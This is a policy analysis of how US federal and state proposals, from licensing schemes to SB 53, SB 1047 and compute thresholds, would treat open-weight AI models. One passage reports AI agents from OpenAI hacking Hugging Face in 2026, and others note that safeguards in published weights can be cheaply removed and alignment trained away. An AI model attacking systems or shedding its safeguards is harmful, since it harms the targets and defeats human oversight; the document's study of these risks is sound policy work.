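### The marginal-risk test

Answering the Commerce Department's questions required a standard for what counted as evidence against publishing weights. In February 2024, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a test based on marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They objected to studies that showed an open model could do something harmful but did not compare this with what people could already do. The 25 authors came mostly from universities, though some worked for Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, which had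 an interest in open models.

Their test has six steps. They illustrated it with two kinds of misuse, and came to opposite conclusions about the open models of early 2024:

| Step | Finding flaws in software automatically | Making sexual images of real people without their consent |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to governments, look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of people they know or of public figures |
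| Existing risk | Attackers have long had automatic tools for this | People already used photo editors and simpler AI tools |
| Existing defences | Companies use similar tools to fix flaws first, and pay outsiders to report them | Online platforms can remove the images, but the software is widespread |
| Evidence of marginal risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with an open model | Open models made this far easier for non-experts, and there were several real incidents |
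| Ease of new defences | AI also helps defenders, who have better access to their own systems | Nobody can recall the models, but authorities can act against versions made for this purpose |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders keep their access to the best tools, and better models do not tip the balance sharply towards attackers | Users may move to anonymous or encrypted services |
| Result | Low marginal risk | Considerable marginal risk |

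Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to seven earlier studies and found the analysis incomplete in six, including Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks. Kapoor and colleagues claimed that none of the six showed by itself that open models had increased the danger, but they did not claim that the studies were wrong.

The comparison is useful because it separates a documented harm from a feared one. But image generators small enough to run on a phone or laptop can produce the images, and a licence for frontier models would not have covered those generators. The best evidence of marginal risk therefore supported rules against making and distributing the images with any model, and did little to support licensing frontier models.

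The finding about software also depends on when it was made. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* recounts. OpenAI had not published those agents' weights, so the attack does not show what an open release would add. But it casts doubt on the assumption that better models would leave the balance between attackers and defenders roughly unchanged, so someone would need to repeat the test before relying on the finding.

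Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their method does not weigh the risks of a release against its benefits or against the downsides of withholding the model, and that it cannot deal with dangers nobody has thought of. They agreed with the supporters of licensing that a release is irreversible, but did not conclude from this that a developer should have to prove its model safe.

### The government's review of open weights

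The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, carried out the review Biden had ordered. It asked for public comments in February 2024, received 332, and held two public events. In July it published its findings in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

Its officials also looked for marginal risk but defined it more strictly. They counted a risk only if it was greater with published weights than with private ones, and greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines. A risk could justify restricting a future model only if it also exceeded the risk from weights that were already public.

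Comparing a new model with existing open ones makes sense for any single decision, since withholding a model achieves little if people can download an equally dangerous one. But if each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release may seem acceptable, and over several years the small increases could add up to a large one that nobody intended. NTIA did caution that the existence of one unsafe open model does not make it wise to publish another.

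NTIA concluded that there was too little evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government "should not restrict" the publication of weights "at this time", partly because a ban would stop outsiders from producing much of the evidence officials needed. It also worried that research and investment would move abroad, and noted that some commenters considered publishing weights to be speech protected by the First Amendment.

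NTIA postponed the question of licensing. It wanted the government to collect evidence about particular dangers, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act when the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. It also wanted criteria for deciding which models should be tested before anyone published their weights. If the evidence became strong enough, the possible responses included requiring a licence before release, allowing only hosted access, and banning distribution of a model completely.

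An appendix shows how such a decision might work for weapons. Officials would ask how much training a person needed to make a particular weapon with a model's help, and how hard it was to buy the materials. If someone with a relevant master's degree could do it with materials from an unregulated specialist supplier, the government would consider restricting either that class of models or the materials. If the person needed a doctorate and the supplier was already heavily regulated, the government might do nothing. NTIA offered these thresholds only as an illustration, but they show that evidence of danger would not automatically lead to a restriction on weights, and that controlling a chemical might work better.

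### Evidence that comes too late

For supporters of licensing, the obvious weakness of this plan is that it may take a disaster to provide decisive evidence for restrictions. Anderljung and colleagues had argued that dangerous abilities can go unnoticed until after release, and that acting after the fact is not enough for the most serious harms. NTIA acknowledged much the same problem. Most research examined already released models, and the agency warned that evidence to justify restrictions "might arise only after those AI models, closed or open, have been released".

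NTIA proposed monitoring the most capable private models. It expected open models to acquire similar abilities within months or years, and called this interval the "policymaking runway". If testers found that a private model could help someone make a weapon, the government would have until an open model could do the same to decide how to respond.

This is a reasonable answer if private models stay ahead of open ones, officials see good tests of the private models, and officials have the power to act before open models catch up. A developer that published the best model in the world would give no such warning, and acting in time is difficult if Congress first has to pass a law. NTIA itself wrote that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks and respond to them effectively. Six months after its report, Trump revoked the order that had compelled companies to share their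 test results.

A licence would not remove the uncertainty either, because the licensing authority would rely on many of the same tests and might approve a model whose dangerous ability nobody had found. When the evidence was unclear, a licensing system would make the developer wait, whereas NTIA's approach would let it publish the weights. The argument for waiting is strongest where a single mistake could start a pandemic, even though the evidence of such a danger was weak in 2024.

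### Transparency laws in the states

California made reporting compulsory again in September 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the new law was the country's first on frontier AI safety. It took effect on 1 January 2026.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The state can seek up to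 $1 million for each violation.

SB 53 has no exemption for open models. It defines deploying a model as making it available for others to use, modify or copy, which includes publishing weights. Before or at release, the developer must publish a report on the model's intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments, their results and any role outside evaluators played. It does not have to hire an outside auditor or wait for the state's approval.

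Some details of the law suit open developers. The required framework covers security for "unreleased" weights, so it does not imply that weights must stay private. Giving outsiders a model mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment, which might exempt a research release like Meta's first release of LLaMA if the model were large enough for the law to apply. A small business that fine-tunes a downloaded model is also unlikely to be covered, because coverage depends on how much computation the business itself has used.

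The duty to report incidents is less useful for open models. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The developer of a hosted model may discover misuse in its own records, but one that has published its weights will probably have to learn about it from the victims, the police or the press.

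California's law also includes the idea of marginal risk. Under the law, a model's output does not create a catastrophic risk if the same information is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. So unlike NTIA, California does not let a developer excuse a dangerous answer because an older open model would have given it too.

California's law would not necessarily stop a company from publishing a dangerous model. Publishing it would break the law if the company had promised in its framework to withhold models above a certain level of risk. Without that promise, the company could disclose the danger and publish the model anyway. The state enforces commitments that companies largely write for themselves, whereas a licensing authority would have set the standard.

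The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* noted that New York was still considering its own bill when Newsom signed SB 53. New York has since enacted the RAISE Act. WXXI News and the legal publisher Mondaq reported in 2026 that developers must register from that November and that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The registration requirement brings New York closer than California to what Hadfield and colleagues had proposed. Illinois legislators took up the same general approach in SB 315.

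### Licensed auditors

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, tried to add independent checks to transparency requirements. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) described a 269-page draft they circulated in June. Large frontier developers would publish a safety plan. Every six months, licensed auditors with full access to a developer's records, staff and systems would check that it was following its plan. Each violation could cost a developer up to $1 million a day.

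The draft would also have required developers to disclose, before releasing a new model, which risks they had assessed, what they found and how they responded. For someone publishing weights, this is a little stricter than California's rule, which allows the report and the model to appear together. In exchange, the draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. The auditing and transparency duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

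In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the Frontier Act with four other sponsors. According to WLRN's summary, the bill would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could license independent organisations to assess AI companies. The companies' duties would depend on their revenue and resources. Models would not need licences, so a developer could presumably publish weights without the government's permission.

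The bill does contain one power that resembles a regulator's veto. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobeying. But the government would have to notice the danger and intervene. It might do so in time if an auditor raised the alarm during training, but a suspension after the weights were released would not affect copies people had already downloaded. The bill was still under consideration in mid-September 2026, when the House was about to break until after the November elections.

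A shorter bill introduced on the same day, the AI Kill Switch Act, could be much harder on open models. Its sponsors, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, want developers of advanced AI to maintain ways to shut down their systems, which could include cutting off users. OpenAI or Anthropic could do that with a hosted model, but a company could not do it with a model whose weights it had published.

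## Would a licence have required hosted access?

A law that requires developers to be able to switch off their models effectively prevents them from publishing the weights, even if it never mentions weights. Howard made a similar complaint about the licences that researchers and senators proposed in 2023. He expected licensing to confine the best models to services such as ChatGPT.

That complaint could mean that the proposals would have banned open release outright, left the decision to a regulator, or formally allowed open release but set conditions that only a hosted model could meet.

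### No ban in the main proposals

Anderljung and colleagues treated publishing a model's weights as one kind of "broad deployment", along with offering a chatbot or an API. Under their deployment licence, a developer would have needed permission to deploy a frontier model widely by any of these routes. Their description of the licence did not require the regulator to approve chatbots and refuse open releases.

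They also seem to have expected some open releases to go ahead, since they suggested not publishing models "until doing so appears sufficiently safe", which would be odd wording for a permanent ban. In an appendix, they worried that someone might download a model just below a compute threshold and train it past the threshold. They suggested minimal rules for publishing such models rather than a ban.

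AGORA's copy of the Blumenthal–Hawley framework neither permits nor forbids open release. Bengio and Matheny came closest to asking for a ban, but each spoke only for himself. Bengio softened his suggestion later in the same hearing, and Matheny wanted a regulator to have the power to refuse permission, which it might use rarely or every time.

The proposals therefore largely left the decision to a regulator, though a regulator who has to apply a list of conditions can approve only the releases that meet them.

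### The conditions one by one

The table compares the conditions in the paper by Anderljung and colleagues with those in the framework. Some of the paper's conditions would have applied only to models that testers had found dangerous or could not confidently call safe.

| Condition | Anderljung and colleagues | The framework | Could a developer meet it and still publish the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
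| Testing before release | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the tests would have to cover what other people could do by changing the model |
| Outside scrutiny | Yes, by expert testers and auditors | Yes, through audits of companies seeking licences | Yes before release; afterwards outsiders can study the model freely, but nobody can check every modified copy |
| Risk management | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the measures take effect before release |
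| Incident reporting | Yes | Yes | Partly; the developer can report what it hears about, but has no records of how people use the model |
| Customer checks | Yes, for models with some severe risks | No | No, if anyone can download the weights |
| Limits on fine-tuning | Yes, for models with some severe risks | No | Only if the weights themselves resist harmful changes |
| Monitoring of use | Yes | No | No, though the developer can follow published research and news reports |
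| Updating safeguards | Yes | No | Only in new versions, which users may ignore |
| Withdrawal | Yes, as a prudent practice | Not mentioned | No; the developer can only stop distributing new copies |
| Export limits | Limits on giving weights to high-risk parties, where the tests are inconclusive | Yes, in a separate clause from the licence | No, if publishing counts as a transfer |

As worded, the framework did not require hosted access, because a developer could meet every requirement of its licence and then publish the weights. The main obstacle was the export clause, if it covered publishing weights.

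Anderljung and colleagues asked for much more, and several of their conditions assume that the developer stays in control after release. For example, a company cannot check the identity of people who download its model's weights from someone else. It could approve each recipient, as Meta did with LLaMA, but that would not be an open release.

Some conditions that an open developer can meet may still be harder for it than for a company that hosts its model. Anderljung and colleagues wanted outside testers to work in conditions close to those of a real user, with the same features. Users of a hosted model face the developer's filters and account checks, but users of a published model can train it further and run it without any filters, so testers would have to examine that use too. Anderljung and colleagues also wanted outsiders to assess changes to a model before the developer made them. An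 open developer could submit its own changes for review, but not those made by thousands of strangers after the model is published.

Only some of the monitoring that Anderljung and colleagues wanted would have required hosted access. They wanted developers to watch how customers built products on an API, which is impossible with downloaded weights. But they also wanted developers to keep up with publications about new ways to enhance models, which developers can do even after releasing the weights.

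A regulator can also rewrite the monitoring condition. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI encourages developers of published models to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to businesses that build on the models, because published models are difficult to monitor. An American licensing authority could have made the same concession. This would be reasonable for dangers that a developer can foresee, but the main reason for monitoring is to catch dangers the developer did not foresee.

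A developer might try to restrict uses of a published model through its terms of use. Özcan and colleagues pointed out that such terms are often hard to enforce. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but its open models had allegedly been used for Chinese military purposes. Terms of use are unlikely to stop a foreign army, though they may influence a company that can be sued.

Hosted access lets a developer withdraw a model at short notice, so everyone who depends on it may suddenly lose it. Anderljung and colleagues therefore advised against using a frontier model where quick withdrawal would be too risky, unless strong measures were in place to prevent a failure. A hospital running its own copy of a published model could keep using it after a withdrawal, but would be responsible for installing any fixes.

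### One model with four possible test results

Suppose a company has trained a general-purpose assistant that knows a lot of biology and applies for a deployment licence to publish the weights. If the regulator uses the four example rules that Anderljung and colleagues proposed, the company's options depend on what the testers find.

If the risk assessment finds that severe risk is extremely unlikely, *Frontier AI Regulation* would add no further restrictions, and the company could publish the weights or host the model. Testers would have to assume that users will enhance the model substantially, so the assessment allows for some of what happens after an open release.

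Testing might find no severe risk but leave notable uncertainty. For example, an assistant might read and combine scientific papers as well as a person does and have produced no new insights, but the testers cannot rule out that a better technique would elicit them. Anderljung and colleagues thought it might then be appropriate to restrict the transfer of weights to high-risk parties and to monitor the model carefully for perhaps 12 months. Publishing the weights would give them to everyone, including those parties, so a regulator who imposed the restriction would have to refuse permission to publish.

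But the restriction was optional. As a compromise, the company could host the assistant for a year, then publish its weights if nothing alarming turned up. By then the model would probably be worth less to the company, but publishing it might also add less risk, since other models might have caught up.

**Some severe risks, but also safe uses.** The assistant can help create vaccines, but it could also predict which pathogens would escape vaccine immunity, so the company would have to use strong safeguards, such as identity checks and strict monitoring. Anderljung and colleagues did not make every safeguard on their list compulsory, but they wanted a rigorous assessment of whether the safeguards were reliable. A company that could not see who was using its model or refuse them access would have little evidence to give the assessor. In practice, it could get this licence only for a hosted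 model.

If the assistant posed severe risks that nobody could reduce with enough confidence, the company could not lawfully deploy it at all, whether by hosting it as a chatbot or by publishing its weights. Further experiments would also call for great caution and might need the regulator's approval.

Howard's complaint is therefore right about models that have both severe risks and safe uses, and it may be right for a year or so about models with inconclusive tests. It would be right about frontier models in general only if most of them fell into those two groups, which is possible. Anderljung and colleagues wanted to regulate these models because nobody could be sure they were safe, so inconclusive results might have been common. A cautious regulator would also have a reason to judge results inconclusive, because it could correct a mistake about a hosted model but not about one whose weights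 had been published.

A model's risk can also change after release. Testers might find no severe risk in the assistant, and two years after the company publishes it, someone might discover a technique that makes it dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to update their safeguards promptly in such a case, but noted that this may be possible only if the model has not spread, for example because people use it through an API. A regulator that demanded this ability for every model would have to refuse all open releases, including a chatbot that answers school biology questions. Anderljung and colleagues probably did not intend such a strict rule, because they asked for no extra restrictions on a model like that.

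### What revoking a licence could still do

Revoking a published model's licence would stop its developer from distributing new copies. If the law also covered websites that distribute models and cloud companies that run them, they would have to remove the model too, and many users would need to rent a computer elsewhere. However, a cloud company would first have to know which models its customers were running.

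Most businesses would probably give up the model if using it became unlawful, but foreign governments and criminals with their own hardware could keep using it. How much this matters depends on the harm. Making the model inconvenient to obtain could prevent many fake images from being made, but one remaining copy may be enough to help someone make a pathogen.

The threat of losing a licence might do more to prevent harm than revocation itself, because a company that expects to need licences for future models has a reason to test the current one carefully. Once the weights are public, revocation could increase the risk if it stopped the developer from publishing a safer version, so a sensible regulator would still allow that.

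### Safeguards built into the weights

The best argument that a licence could have allowed open release, even for models with dangerous abilities, is that controlling users is only a way to prevent harm. If the weights cannot help anyone make a weapon, it matters much less who downloads them. Amodei had told the Senate that more durable safeguards might be possible.

A developer might train the model so that it still refuses the same requests after later changes. The developer could also leave dangerous material out of the training data, an approach Seger and colleagues had discussed.

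If durable safeguards worked, the developer would not need a way to check customers or monitor strangers. The four levels depend on the risk that remains after users have done their best to enhance the model, so the regulator would place a model that stayed safe at the lowest level, and the developer could publish it. Licensing would then give companies a good reason to work on such safeguards, since success would let them release a model they would otherwise have to host.

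Özcan and colleagues reported in July 2025 that people could still bypass or weaken the safeguards in published models at little cost, and that well-meaning users sometimes weakened them by accident in ways that standard tests did not detect. As of October 2026, no one appears to have shown that built-in safeguards would reliably withstand a determined and well-funded user.

Better research might change that, but two difficulties would remain. The first is that dangerous and useful abilities are often closely related. Anderljung and colleagues noted that nearly all attempts to stop bad uses of a model also hinder good ones. The knowledge that helps the vaccine assistant anticipate an escaping pathogen is probably also useful for designing a vaccine, so leaving it out might make the model safe but much less useful for its purpose. The approach is more promising for knowledge that has few peaceful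 uses.

A developer would also find it hard to prove that a safeguard will last. If a hosted model's safeguard fails after a year, the developer can repair it, but a safeguard inside published weights has to keep working for as long as anyone has a copy, even against methods not yet invented. A regulator might accept a few successful tests for a model that could do moderate harm, but it would reasonably want a much larger margin of safety where failure could lead to a pandemic.

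### California's shutdown duty

People drafting AI bills after 2023 soon had to decide how to treat open weights. California's SB 1047 was not a licensing scheme, since developers would not have needed the state's permission, but one of its duties seemed to rule out open release. Before training a model, a developer would have needed the ability to shut it down promptly, according to a summary of an early version of the bill by the legislation tracker LegiPlex.

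Supporters of open models worried that only developers of closed models could comply, as MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reported. Legislators responded in 2024 by amending the bill so that the shutdown duty would no longer apply to a model that people had obtained under a licence "not granted by the licensor on a discretionary basis". Here the licence is the developer's terms of use. A typical open licence is available to anyone who accepts the terms, so the developer has no discretion over who gets it.

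Oddly, this wording would have put a heavier duty on a company that screened the recipients of its weights than on one that gave them to everybody. For the first LLaMA, for example, Meta decided on each application separately, so its licence was discretionary. If the model had been large enough for the bill to cover, the shutdown duty could have applied to the researchers' copies.

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, a later text, kept the duty to be able to carry out a full shutdown, "as defined". Under that definition, a developer had to be able to stop training the model and to stop the copies and derivatives it controlled, but not copies that other people were running. This was a better solution, because Meta had no more control over an approved researcher's copy than over an anonymous one. The duty to report safety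 incidents within 72 hours similarly covered derivatives only if the developer controlled them, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024).

These changes removed a duty that no open developer could have met, but they did not make open release easy. As Pillsbury explained, a developer's written safety protocol had to address the possibility that someone would modify the model in a way that could cause critical harm. The bill also prohibited developers from deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on computing power to fine-tune a published model would have had no duties under the bill, so the original developer had to consider what all those people might do with the weights before releasing them.

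Under SB 1047, the developer would have made that judgement itself, whereas a licensing authority would have made it under the 2023 proposals. A court could have intervened later. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) gave the example of a court ordering a developer to reduce an unreasonable risk before it continued to distribute a model commercially. Like suspending a licence, such an order would have done little about weights that people had already downloaded. It is also unclear whether it would have covered a model released for free.

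California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 (Tech Policy Press, *California Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024).

### The Center for AI Policy's permits

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington research group, proposed something much closer to the licences proposed in 2023. Its *Release* (2024) announced a complete model bill that April for members of Congress to adopt or borrow from. The bill would have created a federal agency to regulate frontier AI and issue permits.

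Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and supports strict rules for the most advanced models, went through the bill section by section in *RTFB*. By his account, models of "high concern" would have needed separate permits for hardware, training, possession of the weights and deployment. This category included models with at least one ability that could pose a major security risk, and models at or very near the frontier whose dangers nobody yet fully understood.

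The agency would have scored each application for a deployment permit on criteria such as these:

- evidence that the model was robustly aligned, meaning that it would behave as intended under plausible conditions;
- a plan for tracing the model's outputs or copies;
- a plan to prevent its use in places without adequate AI safety laws;
- a plan to prevent later changes, such as fine-tuning, from making it riskier;
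- a plan to monitor it and shut it down if necessary;
- the danger that it could speed up AI research, spread by itself or help cause a catastrophe.

Mowshowitz counted eight considerations in the original and thought an open model would fail five of them completely. Once copies are on other people's computers, nobody can trace them, monitor them, shut them down, keep them out of particular countries or prevent changes to them. He added alignment to the list because users can train it away.

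The draft nevertheless included a section on open models. It required the agency to weigh the risk that an open model might be "difficult or impossible to remove from the market" against the benefits of transparent and collaborative development. The agency also had to make "no automatic determinations", so it could not refuse an application just because the developer wanted to publish the weights. Mowshowitz thought this made little sense. He argued that, under any reasonable criteria, publishing the weights of a model dangerous enough to be of high concern had to be illegal. He thought a developer might still share the source code or the training data.

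He is right that the criteria heavily favour hosted models. But the drafters set no pass mark and left the agency to decide how to combine the scores. A model could be of high concern simply because it was close to the frontier. If tests showed that such a model could not spread by itself, speed up AI research or help make weapons, it might do well on the remaining considerations and get a permit. The outcome would have been hard to predict, since a panel of three randomly selected judges would decide each application.

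The permit to possess weights looks like a bigger obstacle. The agency would have judged an applicant partly on whether it knew its customers' real identities and limited access to people who had permits of their own, and a developer that releases weights openly does neither. Using a frontier model without a permit would also have been a misdemeanour, so someone who downloaded an approved open model might have committed a crime by running it, unless the developer's permit covered the public. The bill required officials to consider open release fairly, but an open release of a frontier model could hardly have met its criteria.

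The drafters rejected this kind of criticism. After a writer for Reason claimed that the bill would force all open-source AI projects to track their users, Jason Green-Lowe, the group's executive director, called the claim false in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*. He replied that open projects would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to apply the safety rules fairly to them. His answer holds for small projects, because models of low concern would have faced no restrictions. But he did not explain how the developer of an open frontier model could learn who its users were, or get a permit without knowing.

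### A duty to take part in tests

Hawley and Blumenthal left open release out of their 2023 framework but addressed it directly in S. 2938, a bill they introduced in September 2025. U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) defines deploying an advanced AI system as releasing it, selling it or otherwise providing access to it outside the developer's custody, "including by releasing an open-source" system. The definition covers open release more clearly than it covers a hosted chatbot, whose model never leaves the developer's computers, although the senators presumably meant to include both.

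The bill would make it unlawful to deploy an advanced system unless the developer took part in a new testing programme at the Department of Energy. The developer would also have to give the department whatever it needed for the tests, which could include the code, training data and weights. Anyone who broke these rules would be fined at least $1 million a day.

The bill would ban developers from deploying a system unless they took part in the testing programme and supplied materials on request. The programme would test the system for dangers such as weaponisation by a foreign adversary or loss of human control, give the developer a formal report on the risks it found, and develop recommendations for containing them. But the bill sets no standard that a system must meet, and it does not give the Secretary of Energy the power to refuse permission. A company that had cooperated fully could still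 publish the weights, even if the report found serious risks.

The main uncertainty is what counts as participating. The Secretary might argue that a company had not participated if it published its model before the tests were finished. That reading would let the department delay an open release but not prevent it.

The duty to hand over weights would be easier for an open developer than for a company that keeps them secret, since the open developer plans to publish them anyway. The rules might be harder on businesses that use the open developer's model, because the bill counts anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system for use in commerce as a developer. A small company that adapted a published frontier model and wanted to sell the result might therefore have to join the testing programme. SB 1047 would not have applied to most such companies.

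The tests would have to match or exceed the methods people were likely to use to get round a model's safeguards. Seger and colleagues had recommended that testers also fine-tune a model before its developer published it, but the senators did not say whether testers should do this. Without fine-tuning, a report on an open model could miss some of the most important risks.

The bill leaves licensing for Congress to consider later. Within 360 days, the Secretary would have to use the test results to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight that includes licensing requirements. Congress would then have to decide whether a developer could publish a model that had done badly in the tests.

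## Which open-weight models would the thresholds have covered?

The conditions of a licence would have affected an open release only if the model needed a licence. Altman and "Frontier AI Regulation", the paper by Anderljung and colleagues, proposed licensing models with dangerous capabilities, but they also suggested using training compute to identify those models. The paper gave 10^26 FLOP as an example of a threshold. A licensing scheme with that threshold would not have covered several of the strongest open models of 2025 and 2026, which were trained with far less compute.

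### Why the proposals counted computation

A company that plans to train a model has to know beforehand whether it needs a licence. Nobody can test the model's capabilities yet, but the company knows roughly how much computation it will use, so a development licence has to depend on something like computation. A deployment licence could depend on capability, because there would be a finished model to test.

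Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, listed other advantages. More computation generally makes a model more capable. Computation also costs money, so a high threshold spares developers who could not afford to comply. A company that rents out processors can check the total without learning how the model works. But Heim and Koessler called computation a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They wanted regulators to use it as a first filter, then test the models above the threshold before deciding what restrictions to impose. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also advised against basing high-stakes decisions directly on computation. By this reasoning, a regulator could require a licence application from anyone training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, but should not refuse permission to publish the weights merely because the model exceeded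 that threshold.

When Anderljung and colleagues wrote their paper, 10^26 FLOP was perhaps more than anyone had used to train a model. They estimated that the computing alone for such a model would cost nearly $100 million or more. They suggested exempting all models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, so that universities and small companies could be sure whether the rules applied to them.

The minimal rules they suggested for open releases would have covered models trained with ten or a hundred times less computation than the threshold, down to 10^25 or 10^24 FLOP. They did not explain what the rules would require or how they would fit with the exemption. They worried that people would train a downloaded model past the threshold, but starting from a downloaded model would save very little computation. Someone who started with a 10^25 FLOP model would still have to supply 90% of the total,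 and someone who started with a 10^24 FLOP model would have to supply 99%.

A better reason for the rules is that a model can be improved after training with little extra computation. Heim and Koessler cited estimates that such improvements can raise performance as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training computation would. An open model trained with 10^25 FLOP might then perform like one trained with 10^26. This supports rules for models trained with a tenth of the threshold computation, but hardly for those trained with a hundredth.

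### Estimating a model's training computation

A simple approximation works for most language models:

C = 6ND

C is the number of operations in training, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. Each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model predicts a token. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

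The original LLaMA, which prompted the senators' letter, would have been exempt. Its largest version had 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That is roughly 180 times below the threshold and too low even for the minimal rules.

GPT-4 would probably have been exempt under a 10^26 FLOP threshold too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train it. Yet Blumenthal and Hawley gave GPT-4 as an example of a model whose developer would have to register, so their framework would have applied to less capable models than the 10^26 threshold would.

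The difference matters for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released openly in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Llama 3.1 405B was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, but enough to fall within the band for minimal rules. Its training also took more computation than OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4, so a scheme that used GPT-4 as its benchmark would have covered it. It also exceeds the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, above which the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

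Many newer open models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters for each token. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, gives 1 trillion parameters in total, of which the model uses 32 billion per token. With 15.5 trillion training tokens, the formula gives about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. If the model had used all its parameters for every token, the result would have been 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the threshold. Kimi K2 has more than twice as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B but took about a thirteenth of the computation to train.

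A sparse model would need an enormous amount of text to reach 10^26 FLOP. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. It would have to train on about 340 trillion tokens, roughly 22 times as many as Kimi K2 used. The larger Kimi K3 uses 104.2 billion parameters per token and would need about 160 trillion tokens. But it would reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP with only 16 trillion, so it may well exceed that threshold.

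The formula omits reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model produces many answers and training reinforces those that score well. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended ignoring computation after the main training run, because it usually came to about 1% of that run. Developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning, so this advice looks dated. Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2 Thinking, a later version that reasons before it answers, is 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about 40% more than the formula gives for Kimi K2. But even ten times the formula's figure for Kimi K2 would be below 10^26 FLOP.

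A regulator that did not trust a developer's figures could count processors instead. Heim and Koessler calculated that an Nvidia A100, a common processor for AI training, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. Reaching 10^26 operations would take 10,000 A100s about a year, and longer in practice because processors rarely run at full speed. A data centre operator would probably notice a customer using that many.

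### A threshold that falls

Anderljung and colleagues suggested lowering the threshold over time as training methods improved, but they did not propose a rate. If developers needed a third as much computation each year to reach the same ability, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in July 2023 would fall to 3.3 × 10^25 after one year, 1.1 × 10^25 after two and 3.7 × 10^24 after three.

The table compares this falling threshold with the computation used to train six open models. The figure for Llama comes from the formula, and the others are Epoch AI's estimates.

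| Model | Release | Training computation (FLOP) | Threshold in that month (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| Qwen3-235B | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 7.0 × 10^24 |
| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 7.0 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 6.4 × 10^24 |

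Only Llama 3.1 405B would have needed a licence when it came out. By July 2026 the threshold would have fallen below the figures for all six models, but a licence could have done little about weights that were already public.

The result also depends heavily on the assumed rate. If efficiency doubled each year, none of the six models would have needed a licence at release, but if it quadrupled, Llama, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi would have. Genaiassembling gives an efficiency gain of roughly 2.5 times for Kimi K3 over Kimi K2, which came out about a year earlier. At that yearly rate, even Llama would have narrowly avoided needing a licence. This is one company's figure for one pair of models, and a regulator would need much better evidence to set the rate.

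Lowering the threshold would also cover developers with much less money. At 2023 prices, 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP would cost about $3.7 million. If minimal rules for open models started at a hundredth of that compute, they would apply from about $37,000, which many university groups could afford. Heim and Koessler therefore saw reasons to raise a threshold as well as to lower it, for instance if tests showed that models of a certain size posed little risk.

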